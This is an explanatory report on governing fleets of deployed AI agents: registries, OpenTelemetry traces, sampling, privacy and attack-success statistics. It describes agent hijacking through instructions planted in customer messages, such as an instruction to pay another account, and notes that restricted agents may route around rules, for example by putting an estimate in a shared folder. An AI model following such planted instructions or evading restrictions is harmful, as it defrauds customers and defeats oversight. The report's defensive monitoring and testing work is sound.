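# Runtime governance of deployed AI agent fleets: security profiles, trend detection and audit evidence

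## What is runtime governance of a fleet of AI agents?

Runtime governance of AI agents means observing agents, applying rules to them and changing those rules while the agents are in use. An agent here is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions with software tools to complete a task. The tools might search a database, send an email, make a payment or run code. An organisation's fleet is all the agents it runs or is responsible for, whoever built them.

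Much of the difficulty comes from scale. Suppose an insurer has 500 agents that read claims, look up policies, write to customers and pay out small sums. If each agent takes 1,000 actions a day, that makes 500,000 actions a day, or more than 180 million a year, and a fault that occurs once in a million actions would occur about every other day. No claims department could read all of those actions. Software has to do most of the monitoring, and the insurer's staff need reasons to trust that software that they can also show to an auditor.

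### Execution paths and traces

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) bases its account on the execution path, the ordered steps an agent takes on one task. The paper writes a path as P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), where each step has a type, an input and an output. A step can be a call to a language model, whose output varies from run to run, or a call to a tool, which follows a fixed format. It can also be a delegation to another agent, which produces its own path. At the insurer, a claims agent that receives a report of water damage might ask the model for a plan, look up the policy, hand the photographs to a second agent for an estimate, draft a letter and send it. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths of a handful of steps to thousands.

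The path matters because many violations depend on the order of the steps. In one of their examples, an agent reads from a database and then emails someone outside the organisation. Each action is ordinary, and the agent may have permission for both, but together they may leak confidential data. A reviewer who inspects actions one at a time will miss the leak. The reviewer will also miss anything the system doesn't record as a separate step. For example, if an agent writes and runs a script and the system records this as one step, the reviewer can't see what the script did. Kaptein and Khan's paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and both list an affiliation with Kyvvu, which builds a product for this kind of governance, though the point about sequences does not depend on the product.

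A trace is the stored record of an execution path. The term comes from software engineering. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for collecting data from running software, and its introductory guide, *Observability primer*, defines a span as a single unit of work and a trace as the record of one request's path through a system, made up of one or more spans. For agents, a task produces a trace and each step produces a span.

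### Monitoring and observability

People who govern a fleet of AI agents need to know whether something is wrong and, if so, be able to find out why. These two tasks need different data. IBM's *Observability vs. monitoring*, a vendor's page, assigns the first to monitoring and the second to observability. For the second task, OpenTelemetry considers an application properly instrumented when developers can troubleshoot a problem without adding more instrumentation.

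Suppose the number of emails that the insurer's agents send to outside addresses doubles on a Tuesday. A daily count is enough to detect the increase. To explain it, the staff need the traces behind those emails, which show the claim each agent was handling, the documents it had read beforehand and the version of its instructions. Without those traces, the insurer could do little to prevent the problem from recurring. Even a full trace records only the text that went into the model and the text that came out, so it doesn't explain the computation in between.

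LeadDev, a publication for software engineers and their managers, has published an argument that neither term has a specific technical meaning, that the two reflect different eras, and that marketing has made both less clear. That seems a fair criticism of the labels, but a count is still different from a trace, whatever a vendor calls its product.

### Why approval before launch is not enough

Most organisations already have procedures for admitting people and software to their systems. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that agents fit neither procedure. Staff join once and stay for years, and a software service is set up once and runs for months. An agent may exist only briefly, chooses its actions as it runs, and is often discovered only after it has started work. If someone in the insurer's claims department connects an agent to a shared mailbox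 on Monday and deletes it on Friday, a committee that approves agents once a month will never hear of it. Controls that cover only declared agents miss the ones that skipped approval.

Even when an agent does come up for approval, reviewers have no single behaviour to approve, because the agent can act differently each time it runs on the same task. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions, for 8,000 runs in all. The agents had only three tools, for searching for documents, retrieving one, and giving an answer. Even so, they averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences over ten runs of the same question, depending on the model. Agents were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they used one or two sequences, and 41–65% of the time where they used four or more. Mehta's controls indicate that some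 of that gap comes from the difficulty of the questions.

The variation between runs has a pattern, which makes it easier to measure. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office-type tasks, ten times each, and compared the resulting 1,140 traces in pairs. Similarity in tool order is 1 − d/m, where d is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of tool names into the other, and m is the length of the longer sequence. If one run searches the mail, looks up a contact and books a meeting, while another skips the contact, then d is 1, m is 3 and the similarity is 0.67. The average over all pairs was 0.87, so the agents mostly called the same tools in the same order. The arguments, which are the values an agent passes to a tool, such as a search term or a date, were less consistent, scoring 0.69 on a separate measure of overlap.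 When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

Yagubyan found that differences in arguments did not predict whether the agent completed its task. These differences can still matter for security, because the recipient of an email is also an argument. The study also simulated its tools and used models that newer ones have since replaced, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is now.

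A test before launch therefore samples from a range of behaviour, and the sample is small compared with the number of actions the fleet takes after launch. Suppose the insurer puts an agent through 3,000 test actions and sees no violation. If each action has an independent chance p of breaking a rule, the chance of seeing no violation is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.001. The result is therefore still consistent with a rate of about one violation in a thousand actions, and at that rate the fleet would commit 500 a day. To rule out more than one violation a day across the fleet with the same 95% confidence, the insurer would need about 1.5 million test actions without a violation. These figures assume that conditions after launch match those of the test.

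They usually don't stay matched for long, because developers revise prompts, suppliers replace models, and people add tools. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a well-documented example from spring 2026. On 4 March, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, roughly how much the model works through a problem before it answers, from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped a caching change that contained a bug, and on 16 April it added an instruction to be less wordy. It had reversed or repaired all three changes by 20 April, after six weeks of user complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the underlying model weights were not the cause, so a record of the model version alone would have shown none of the changes.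 Anthropic wrote that it could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and that its internal evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. The changes harmed code quality rather than security, but a similar change could weaken an agent's resistance to attack.

Attackers also change their methods. NIST, the US standards institute, has run experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. It advises that evaluations need to adapt, because testers can find new weaknesses in systems that resist known attacks. It also advises that trying each attack several times may give a more realistic result than trying it once. In a public competition whose data NIST helped to analyse, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. Few organisations could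 test an agent on that scale before launch.

Approval is still useful as the first in a series of measurements. A check at launch can block an agent that has no named owner or stated purpose before it does anything. Tests are also more informative for narrow jobs. In Yagubyan's study, tool sequences had a similarity of 0.89 on clearly specified tasks and 0.79 on deliberately vague ones.

### The state of the field

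*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in March 2026 as AI 800-4, describes what practitioners know and lack in this area. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, then held three workshops in April and May 2025. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team extended its reading to 87 papers. The report credits about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists attendance of 33, 26 and 157 at the three workshops, a total of 216, but elsewhere gives the number of participants as over 250.

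Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any type of measurement after a system goes into use, which takes in both of the questions above. They divide it into six categories:

| Category | Question | One difficulty that Rao and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift and falling performance |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many components |
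| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Limited understanding of what users intend |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and directives? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Defining measures of benefit to people |

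Governing a fleet at runtime mainly concerns security and compliance, but it also involves two of the other categories. Drift, a lasting change relative to earlier behaviour, falls under functionality, and the logs that all of this depends on fall under operations. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap.

The main finding is that people across the field agree that monitoring is needed, but best practices, validated methods and common terms are still "nascent". Participants complained that it was often unclear what to monitor, and that nobody had said what should happen once a monitor found an anomaly. They mostly struggled with what to look for when monitoring compliance, whereas for functionality they had a better idea of what to look for and wanted to know how to measure it. Nobody settled how monitoring differs from an audit. The evidence is participants' opinions,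 taken from notes rather than recordings, and the review of papers stopped in June 2025, before most of the agents now in use existed. It is reliable on what practitioners found hard, but much less so on how well any method works.

### The working cycle

There is no agreed method for runtime governance, so published designs divide the work in different ways. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists seven functions, including authority, enforcement, observability and adaptation, and describes its terms as its own working vocabulary. The designs share a cycle of six activities: registering the agents, recording what they do, measuring it, comparing the measurements over time, changing the rules, and keeping evidence of the whole cycle.

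The insurer would start with an agent registry that lists the owner, purpose, version, tools and permissions of each of its 500 agents. Kaptein and colleagues add a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the agent's definition. If someone edits the prompt or adds a tool, the hash no longer matches, and the agent has to be registered again as a new version before it starts another task. The insurer also needs to search for undeclared agents, or it will miss the claims department's mailbox agent.

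From then on the insurer stores each path as a trace and uses the traces, along with the results of deliberate attacks, to draw up a security profile for each agent. The profile is a dated, versioned set of measurements of what the agent can reach, how well it resists attack and how often it breaks rules. To see whether security is getting worse, the insurer compares each new profile with a baseline, the behaviour it measured earlier. Kaptein and colleagues count detecting such a decline among the open problems, because an agent can shift by small amounts, each within tolerance, until the total is large, and someone has to decide in advance how much total change to allow.

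When the insurer finds a problem in the comparison, it changes the rules. A policy engine, the component that checks agents' proposed or completed actions against machine-readable rules, then applies the new version to every agent at once. This is convenient but dangerous, because a badly drafted rule about payments could halt claims across the company within minutes. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule in a mode that only flags what it would have stopped, and checking the results against a representative sample of traces before the rule takes effect.

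The insurer has to collect evidence during this process, because nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. If it stores the version of the rules in force with each step, an auditor in October can check whether the rules allowed an agent to send a letter in March. The new rule also changes the behaviour that the insurer is measuring. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents to act in ways that nobody anticipated. An agent that may no longer email an estimate might put it in a shared folder instead. The insurer then has to measure again, because the old baseline no longer describes how the fleet behaves.

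## What must be recorded about each agent and each action?

Measuring a fleet requires an agent registry and traces of what the agents did. If a trace comes from an agent that isn't in the registry, nobody knows whom to ask about it. For a registered agent that leaves no traces, the insurer knows only what someone meant it to do.

### The registry entry

Published designs ask for different fields, but they overlap enough to sketch an entry for the insurer's claims agent.

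| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and version | claims-handler, version 14 | Match a trace to this entry |
| Owner | Head of household claims | Find someone who can stop or repair the agent |
| Purpose | Settle water-damage claims up to £2,000 | Judge whether an action was in scope |
| Risk class | High | Decide how closely to watch it |
| Model and prompt version | Supplier's model name, prompt 31 | Explain a change in behaviour |
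| Tools | Policy lookup, estimating agent, letters, payments | Work out what it could damage |
| Credentials | Its own service identity | Attribute its actions and withdraw its access |
| Hash of the definition | 9f2c… | Detect an edit that nobody registered |

Each agent's record needs separate fields for risk class and access. In the TechTarget interview *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, who runs the governance vendor Roval, distinguishes the risk of what an agent is designed to do from its "blast radius", which depends on everything it can reach. An agent that summarises meetings has a harmless purpose, but if it can read and send email from every mailbox in the claims department, an attacker who hijacks it can too.

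It also helps to record which tools only read and which can change something. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

The hash Kaptein and colleagues proposed detects changes only in the parts of the definition it covers. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* points out that a model reads a tool's description when it decides what to call. Editing that description can change the agent's behaviour while the code and package versions stay the same, so the hash should cover prompts and tool descriptions as well as code. The hash will still match if a supplier sends requests for the same model name to a different model, so the trace also has to record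 which model replied.

### Finding unregistered agents

Baum describes several ways agents go unregistered. Developers build them as side projects, then change jobs and forget to turn them off. Departments connect them to outside tools without telling anyone. Software suppliers embed them in products the organisation already uses, and often switch them on by default.

Existing inventories tend to miss AI agents. A list of servers omits them because they have no network addresses of their own, and a list of applications misses them because one software product may contain several agents. An identity system may show that an employee's credential is active without showing that an agent is using it 200 times an hour. Baum sells a product for this problem and gives no counts of missed agents, but an organisation can check for each of these gaps itself.

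The insurer can search its identity system for credentials that software has used, and its network logs for machines that connect to model suppliers. It can also check the administration pages of its software subscriptions, which list active AI features and the outside applications that staff have connected to their accounts. Each of these searches can miss some AI use. A supplier's built-in agent runs on the supplier's servers, so its model calls never cross the insurer's network. Participants in NIST's workshops also told Rao and colleagues that they didn't know which AI services staff were using on personal devices, and all three searches could miss those services.

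*Five Primitives* looks for ungoverned agents where the sources disagree. A running program that holds a credential but appears in no code is a large governance problem, while code that defines an agent but never runs is not one. Let C, N and A be the sets of agents that the insurer finds through credentials, network traffic and software accounts, and let R be the registry. The agents to investigate are (C ∪ N ∪ A) \ R, those found by any search but missing from the registry. The reverse, R \ (C ∪ N ∪ A), contains registered agents with no sign of activity, whose credentials the insurer may be able to withdraw.

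The overlap between two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many agents both have missed, by the same method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a search of credentials finds 60 unregistered agents, a search of network logs finds 50, and 30 appear in both. Together the searches have found 80 different agents. If they are independent, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, which leaves about 20 still to find. The searches are unlikely to be independent, because both can miss an agent on a personal laptop, so the true total is probably higher.

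*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* comes from Aurite AI, which runs its system in a few private pilots. The paper organises governance around five questions: whether an agent exists, what it provably is, whether it may take an action, what happened, and what the agent is made of. It reports no measured outcomes. Aurite has written and tested code to scan for unknown agents, but its running system does not call it yet.

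The part of discovery that does run records attempts by known agents to take a type of action that nobody has defined. The system refuses these attempts, and an operator can then decide whether to define the action type. The system keeps only one row for each organisation and action type, because an agent may keep retrying after a refusal and fill a log that had a row for every attempt. This method finds new behaviour in agents that already request permission, but not agents that never do.

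### One claim, from request to letter

Suppose a customer reports water damage and the claims agent handles the report as described earlier. The trace might contain seven spans.

| Span | Parent | Step | What the insurer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Claims agent receives the request | Customer's message, claim number, agent's identifier and version |
| 2 | 1 | Model call | Model requested, model that replied, text in and out |
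| 3 | 1 | Tool call: look up policy | Policy number as the argument, and the result |
| 4 | 1 | Delegation to the estimating agent | Photographs sent, second agent's identifier and version |
| 5 | 4 | Estimating agent's model call | Text in and out, with an estimate of £1,400 |
| 6 | 1 | Model call | Draft letter |
| 7 | 1 | Tool call: send letter | Recipient, letter, confirmation from the mail system |

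All seven spans carry the same trace identifier, and each one after the first also carries the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. Software can rebuild the tree from these identifiers even if the spans arrive out of order.

In span 2, the model requests the policy lookup. The agent's software then runs the tool in span 3 and passes the result to the next model call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out a format in which the request and the result share a call identifier, so staff can match each result to its request even if the agent looks up three policies at once.

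A delegation can break the trace, because the estimating agent may run on another machine or belong to another company. The usual solution is W3C Trace Context, a web standard that adds the trace identifier and the calling span's identifier to each request between machines. If the estimating agent's supplier ignores these identifiers, span 5 never joins the tree, and the insurer sees only that photographs went out and a number came back. A customer reply three days later starts a new trace, so the insurer also needs a conversation identifier or the claim number to connect the two traces.

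None of these identifiers shows on whose authority the agent acted. *Five Primitives* warns against letting an agent use a person's credentials, because every later log will record the agent's actions under that person's name. In Aurite's design, each agent gets its own credential, which expires within minutes. The platform issues it after checking properties that the agent can't choose, such as where it runs. The agent proves its identity through the connection, so it can't pass as another agent by writing a different name in its request.

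The insurer needs to record this proven identity together with the requester and the permission the agent relied on. Otherwise an investigator who finds a wrong payment can't tell whether a claims handler ordered it, the agent exceeded its instructions, or the permission was too broad. OpenTelemetry's list of fields for an agent span doesn't include one for the requester, so the insurer has to add its own.

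### The state of the OpenTelemetry conventions

If one team stores the model's name under "model" and another under "llm_name", nobody can search the whole fleet with one query. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions standardize the names of such fields. As of spring 2026, they covered the agent's identifier, name and version; the conversation; the model requested and the model that replied; and the amount of text processed.

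OpenTelemetry makes recording prompts and replies optional, because they are likely to contain personal information. It also advises against recording tool definitions by default, because they can be large. An organisation that keeps the defaults will therefore record that the model replied, but not the content of the reply or the tool descriptions the model was given. The registry can supply part of this missing information if it keeps a copy of every registered version.

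OpenTelemetry is well established, but its conventions for generative AI are unfinished. They have the status "Development", and their names have changed often. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in each of the five releases from 1.37 to 1.41, including new fields for tool calls and a set of conventions for MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools. Datadog (2026), a monitoring company, reported that the project moved all its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 so that the group responsible could work without waiting for the main release cycle. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

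These changes can distort measurements over time. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. If the insurer's dashboard counts model calls by the old name, the count will fall as each team upgrades, even though the agents are making just as many calls. OpenTelemetry asks that older recording software keep the old names until its users choose to switch, so a fleet may produce both sets of names for months.

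A talk in the Open Source Summit Europe (2026) programme describes OpenInference, OpenLLMetry and other conventions as solving the same problems with incompatible names. The insurer should store the convention and its version with each span, and translate all the names into one set before counting anything.

### Traccia

*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a governance platform that uses OpenTelemetry for its traces. A developer adds a library to the agent's program and starts it with one call. The library modifies the standard software for calling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so each model call creates a span without further changes to the agent. Developers can mark other functions for recording. The library passes trace identifiers between machines through W3C Trace Context, and it can remove personal data by pattern matching before anything leaves the machine.

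A central service then assembles the spans into a tree and calculates what each task cost. It compares spending, running time and error rates with limits the organisation has set. Traccia also looks for guardrails, which are checks on what goes into or comes out of a model. It detects them from developers' labels, signals in the model supplier's reply, or keywords in error messages. When a task ends, it checks whether the agent called a model or used tools, and lists any expected guardrails it didn't find. The insurer could use this list to find claims agents launched without a check for hijacking attempts. However, a keyword can match by accident, and a guardrail that runs may not work.

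Traccia's registry holds each agent's business purpose, outside suppliers and risk level. The platform keeps registry entries, incidents and human reviews in a separate database that isn't affected when old traces are routinely deleted, so an incident record may outlast the trace that explains it. Traccia can also package its records for auditors, with a hash to reveal later changes.

Naik and colleagues evaluated the design with a worked example and a feature comparison, neither of which is a measured test. The example is a loan-approval assistant in which one guardrail stops requests that try to override the assistant's instructions and another replaces email addresses with a label. The comparison covered Traccia and eight other platforms, and found that only Traccia produced evidence for the EU's AI Act from traces. The paper lists all five authors under the company Algen.AI, one of them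 also under a university, so the comparison is not independent. The paper claims that the platform doesn't affect the application's performance, but gives no detection rate, number of agents or figure for added delay. It shows that these functions can fit together, but how well they work on a fleet is still unknown.

### Where to record

Traccia's library records inside the agent's program. An organisation can also record at a tool gateway (a shared service that passes calls from agents to tools) or in the operating system of the machine that runs the agent.

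| Place | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | Prompts, replies, tool arguments, delegations | Actions by scripts or code that the library doesn't cover; everything, if someone removes the library |
| Tool gateway | Tool, arguments and result for every call that passes through it | The model's reasoning; calls that take another route |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, network connections made | The purpose of an action; usually the content of encrypted traffic; agents on a supplier's machines |

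*Five Primitives* considers checks inside the agent's program the most common kind and structurally the weakest, because the same team changes the agent and its checks, often in the same release. It also says that a gateway must read the content of each call. If the gateway records only that an agent contacted the payments service, the insurer won't know whom the agent paid or how much.

An agent's library may record a whole script as one tool call. Operating-system records can show what the script did, because they include every file it opened and every address it contacted, but those events are hard to connect to a particular claim. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* reported in October 2026 that an OpenTelemetry component can now add trace identifiers to logs that programs already write. The component uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the Linux operating system.

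If the insurer records activity in both the operating system and the trace, it can check one record against the other. When the operating system shows twelve outgoing connections during a claim and the trace shows only eleven, someone knows to check whether the twelfth was a routine software update or a leak.

The insurer should also check that the recorder works. Aurite found that a component meant to verify its stored records had verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The insurer could guard against this by sending a harmless test action through each agent every day and confirming that the trace arrives.

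### The cost of storing and reading traces

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical. They give no storage figures, but a rough calculation for the insurer suggests that reading the traces would cost more than storing them.

Much of the text in a trace is repeated, because each model call normally includes the conversation so far. If a task makes 20 model calls and each adds 2 kilobytes of text, storing the full input and output of every call takes 2 + 4 + … + 40 = 420 kilobytes, while storing each piece of text once takes 40 kilobytes.

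Suppose the insurer stores the repetition anyway, and each of its 500,000 daily actions produces 20 kilobytes. That comes to 10 gigabytes a day, or about 3.7 terabytes a year, which ordinary storage can hold. At roughly four characters per token, the unit suppliers use to charge for text, each day's records come to 2.5 billion tokens. Reading them all with a monitoring model priced at $1 per million tokens would cost $2,500 a day, or about $900,000 a year.

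A cheaper method is to run a simple check on everything and send only suspicious cases to the expensive model. If the first check sent 2% of the text to the expensive model, the second check would cost $50 a day. Anthropic used this approach for its constitutional classifiers, which check live model traffic for violations of its policies. Srikumar and Nguyen report that it reduced the extra computation from 23% to about 1%, so earlier estimates of more than 20% are out of date for this kind of check. The 1% figure may not apply to agents, because a monitor needs to read more than one exchange to judge a sequence of actions. The saving also depends on the first check, because any case it misses is never sent to the expensive model.

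Reviewing flagged actions adds staff costs. If monitors flagged one action in a thousand, the insurer would have 500 cases a day, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take almost 42 hours. Srikumar and Nguyen note that reviewers also need to know the business, because they must decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement.

Recording can also slow agents down. Aurite's design requires a network request, a policy check and a stored record before each action. It also requires a helper program beside every agent, which *Five Primitives* calls the largest obstacle to adoption so far. The paper says a governed agent takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one, although later agents can reuse most of it. It gives no figures for delay or expense.

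### Why a uniform sample loses rare events

Keeping only a sample of the records is one way to cut these costs. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of network security, where operators may log one packet in a thousand. Sampling works well for common events. A random 1% of the insurer's daily actions is 5,000 actions. If 2% of all its actions return an error, the error rate in that sample will usually be between 1.6% and 2.4%.

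Sampling works badly for rare events. At 1% sampling, the insurer misses a single violation 99% of the time. The chance of missing all of k separate violations is 0.99ᵏ, which doesn't fall below 5% until k reaches 299, so the agents might send 299 confidential files to strangers before the insurer has a 95% chance of catching even one.

Sampling individual steps is worse still. The leak described earlier consists of a database read followed by an email. If the insurer keeps each step with an independent chance of 1%, it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping both. It should instead keep or discard whole traces.

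The timing of the sampling decision also matters. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available when a span starts so that software can decide whether to keep it. These include the operation type, model and server, but none of them shows whether the step will break a rule. In tail sampling, the software decides after it has the trace, so it can keep every trace that contains a refused action or a payment to a new account. It has to hold unfinished traces until then, which is harder when a task lasts for hours. It is also only certain to keep traces that match its rules, so a new kind of violation still has a 99% chance of being lost.

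The insurer could instead keep a short record of every action, showing the agent, tool, time and outcome, and vary how much of the full text it keeps. At 1 kilobyte each, the short records would take about 180 gigabytes a year. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavier monitoring for agents with more serious tasks, such as compliance checks on loans. The amount of monitoring should also depend on what the agent can reach, because an attacker can use a meeting summariser for other tasks.

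When agents have different sampling rates, the insurer has to weight its counts. Each violation in the sample represents 1/p violations, where p is the chance that the insurer kept that trace. Suppose it keeps every payment trace and finds 40 violations, and keeps 1% of the rest and finds 3. The estimated total is 40 + 3/0.01 = 340. Because 300 of those are estimated from only three violations, the 95% range is wide, from about 100 to 900. The unweighted count of 43 would be far too low, and it would rise if the insurer raised the sampling rate, even if the agents behaved the same.

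### Retention and privacy

Organisations need to keep traces for at least as long as problems take to find. In the Claude Code case, 47 days passed between the first harmful change and the last repair. An organisation that deleted its traces after 30 days would, by the time of the last repair, have none from before the first change to compare with. Laws may set a longer minimum, and privacy rules may set a maximum.

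Traces can identify people even after names are removed. Rao and colleagues cite research on how timestamps and activity details can help an outsider identify a user even when the agent's identifier reveals nothing. Each of the insurer's agents takes an action every 86 seconds on average, so an agent's name and a time to the nearest minute would often point to one customer's claim. Rao and colleagues also report that logs may contain personal data that an organisation can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing other information.

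The published designs deal with this in different ways, and each gives up some ability to investigate. For an undefined type of action, Aurite's system stores only the names of the parameters, in a table with no column for their values. If an agent tried to email a medical report, the record would show that the action had a recipient and an attachment, but not who or what they were. Traccia can replace personal details with labels and keep the surrounding text. But once every email address has the same label, a report sent to the claimant looks the same as one sent to an attacker. Pattern matching may also miss personal information that has no fixed form, such as a customer's description of an illness.

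The insurer could instead replace each address with a code that it calculates from the address and a secret key. The same address always gets the same code, so staff can see that an agent has written to an unfamiliar recipient without seeing who it is. A hash made without a key is easy to reverse for some kinds of data. For example, a computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers and look for a match. If a separate team holds the key, an investigator has to ask that team to identify the recipient, and the insurer can record each request.

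## What is an agent's security profile, and how is it measured?

A security profile is built from the registry and the traces, but it appears to have no standard form. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers on agents that do security work and finds that their assessment methods often can't be compared. It also notes that a record of completed tasks doesn't show whether an agent stayed within its scope or respected its permissions.

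The measures researchers have proposed fall into three groups. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, defines at least one measure in each.

| Part of the profile | What the insurer measures | A measure from Dehghantanha's review |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The data, tools and permissions the agent can reach | Privilege-escalation distance |
| Tested resistance | How often attacks succeed in a defined test | Unsafe action rate |
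| Observed conduct | How often the agent breaks rules in use | Out-of-role action rate |

None of the three is much use alone. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that text which is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Similarly, two agents may fail the same share of attacks when only one of them can make payments, and their failure rates alone would not show that difference in risk.

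### Exposure

The registry already lists the agent's tools and permissions. Dehghantanha turns that list into a measurement by drawing the deployment as a graph. Each node is a stage, such as an inbox, the model or a tool, and each arrow means that one stage can influence the next. Privilege-escalation distance is the number of arrows on the shortest route that starts at a stage an outsider can write to and ends at a privileged action.

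At the insurer, a customer's message reaches the model and the model calls the payment tool, so the distance is 2. If the insurer puts a policy engine between the model and the payment tool, the distance becomes 3. A longer route gives the insurer more places to stop an attack. However, every arrow counts the same, so even a policy engine that approves every payment raises the distance to 3. The measure also doesn't reflect the number of routes.

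*AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026), which scores the exposure of computing assets in general, does count the attack paths that end at an asset, and each extra path raises the score by less than the one before. The score also includes misconfigurations, but the paper warns against simply adding the two, because they may describe the same weakness. For example, if anyone on the internet can write to the claims mailbox, that is the start of the path from a stranger's email to a payment and may also be a misconfiguration, so a sum would count it twice.

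For most purposes the insurer could start with simpler measures: how many customers' files the agent can open, which of its tools can change something, how much it can pay in a day, and who can write text that it reads. These need regular updating because exposure can grow without any change to the agent, for example if someone raises the payment limit or gives a whole department access to a folder.

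### Attack success rate

The insurer tests resistance by attacking its own agent. Suppose it runs a fixed suite of 400 attacks on the claims agent. Each attack hides an instruction in a customer's message or attachment, such as to pay a different account or send out another customer's file. If 8 attacks achieve their goal, the attack success rate is 8/400, or 2.0%.

An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0%, so the rate needs a measure of usefulness beside it. *RATION* (2026), which proposes a form of access control for agents, reports three figures: the attack success rate, the share of users' tasks the agent completes while under attack, and the share it completes when nobody is attacking. *AgentCanary* (2026) also distinguishes between preventing harm and recognising the danger. This distinction matters if the claims agent tries to pay a fraudster and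 the insurer avoids a loss only because the payment system blocks the payment.

Similar-sounding rates can have different denominators. Dehghantanha's unsafe action rate is the share of test scenarios, which may include harmless ones, in which the agent breaks a policy. If the insurer added to its 400 attacks 400 ordinary claims that the agent handled properly, the rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.0% with no change in the agent. A rate per action would be lower still, because one successful attack may involve twenty actions, only one of which breaks a rule.

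Someone also has to decide what counts as a success. Dehghantanha advises never letting the system under test grade itself. He recommends fixed checks for questions they can settle, such as whether a file changed or an outbound connection was made, and an independent model as judge for the rest, with people checking 10–20% of its labels. AgentCanary relies more heavily on a model with written scoring guidelines, on the grounds that fixed rules are hard to apply to long and varied tasks.

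Eight successes in 400 is a small count, and another 400 attacks of the same sort would probably give a different one. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p from n attacks, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.02 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.9%. The insurer should store the 8 and the 400 in the profile as well as the percentage, so that anyone can recalculate it.

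An agent that blocks all 400 attacks in a test could still have a true attack success rate of about 0.75%, by the same calculation used for the 3,000 clean test actions before launch. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 such messages could expect seven or eight to work. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives nearly the same rate, which is a quick way to check a supplier's claim that its agent blocked everything.

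All of these calculations treat the attacks as a random sample of what the agent will face, but in practice someone chose them. The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for kinds of attack that nobody thought to include.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the supplier updates the model, the insurer runs the same 400 attacks again, and 18 succeed. The success rate has risen from 2.0% to 4.5%, with an interval of about 2.9% to 7.0%. The two intervals overlap, and Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of results as unrelated, gives a p-value of about 0.07. On that evidence, the insurer might attribute the rise to chance.

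That would waste information, because the attacks were the same both times. The insurer can match each result with the earlier result for the same attack:

| | Succeeded after the update | Failed after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 6 | 2 |
| Failed before | 12 | 380 |

The exact form of McNemar's test uses only the 14 attacks whose results changed, because the 386 that gave the same result twice provide no information about the direction of change. Of the 14, 12 newly succeed and 2 newly fail. If the update had made no difference, each would have been equally likely to go either way. The chance of 12 or more new successes would then equal the chance of 12 or more heads in 14 coin tosses, which is (91 + 14 + 1)/16,384, or about 0.0065. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives 0.013.

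So a split this uneven would be rare if the update were harmless, and the insurer has good reason to examine the 12 attacks before releasing the new version to customers. To judge the damage, the insurer needs the size of the change, which is a rise of 2.5 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.7 to 4.3. The p-value doesn't measure the damage, and it isn't the probability that the update was harmless.

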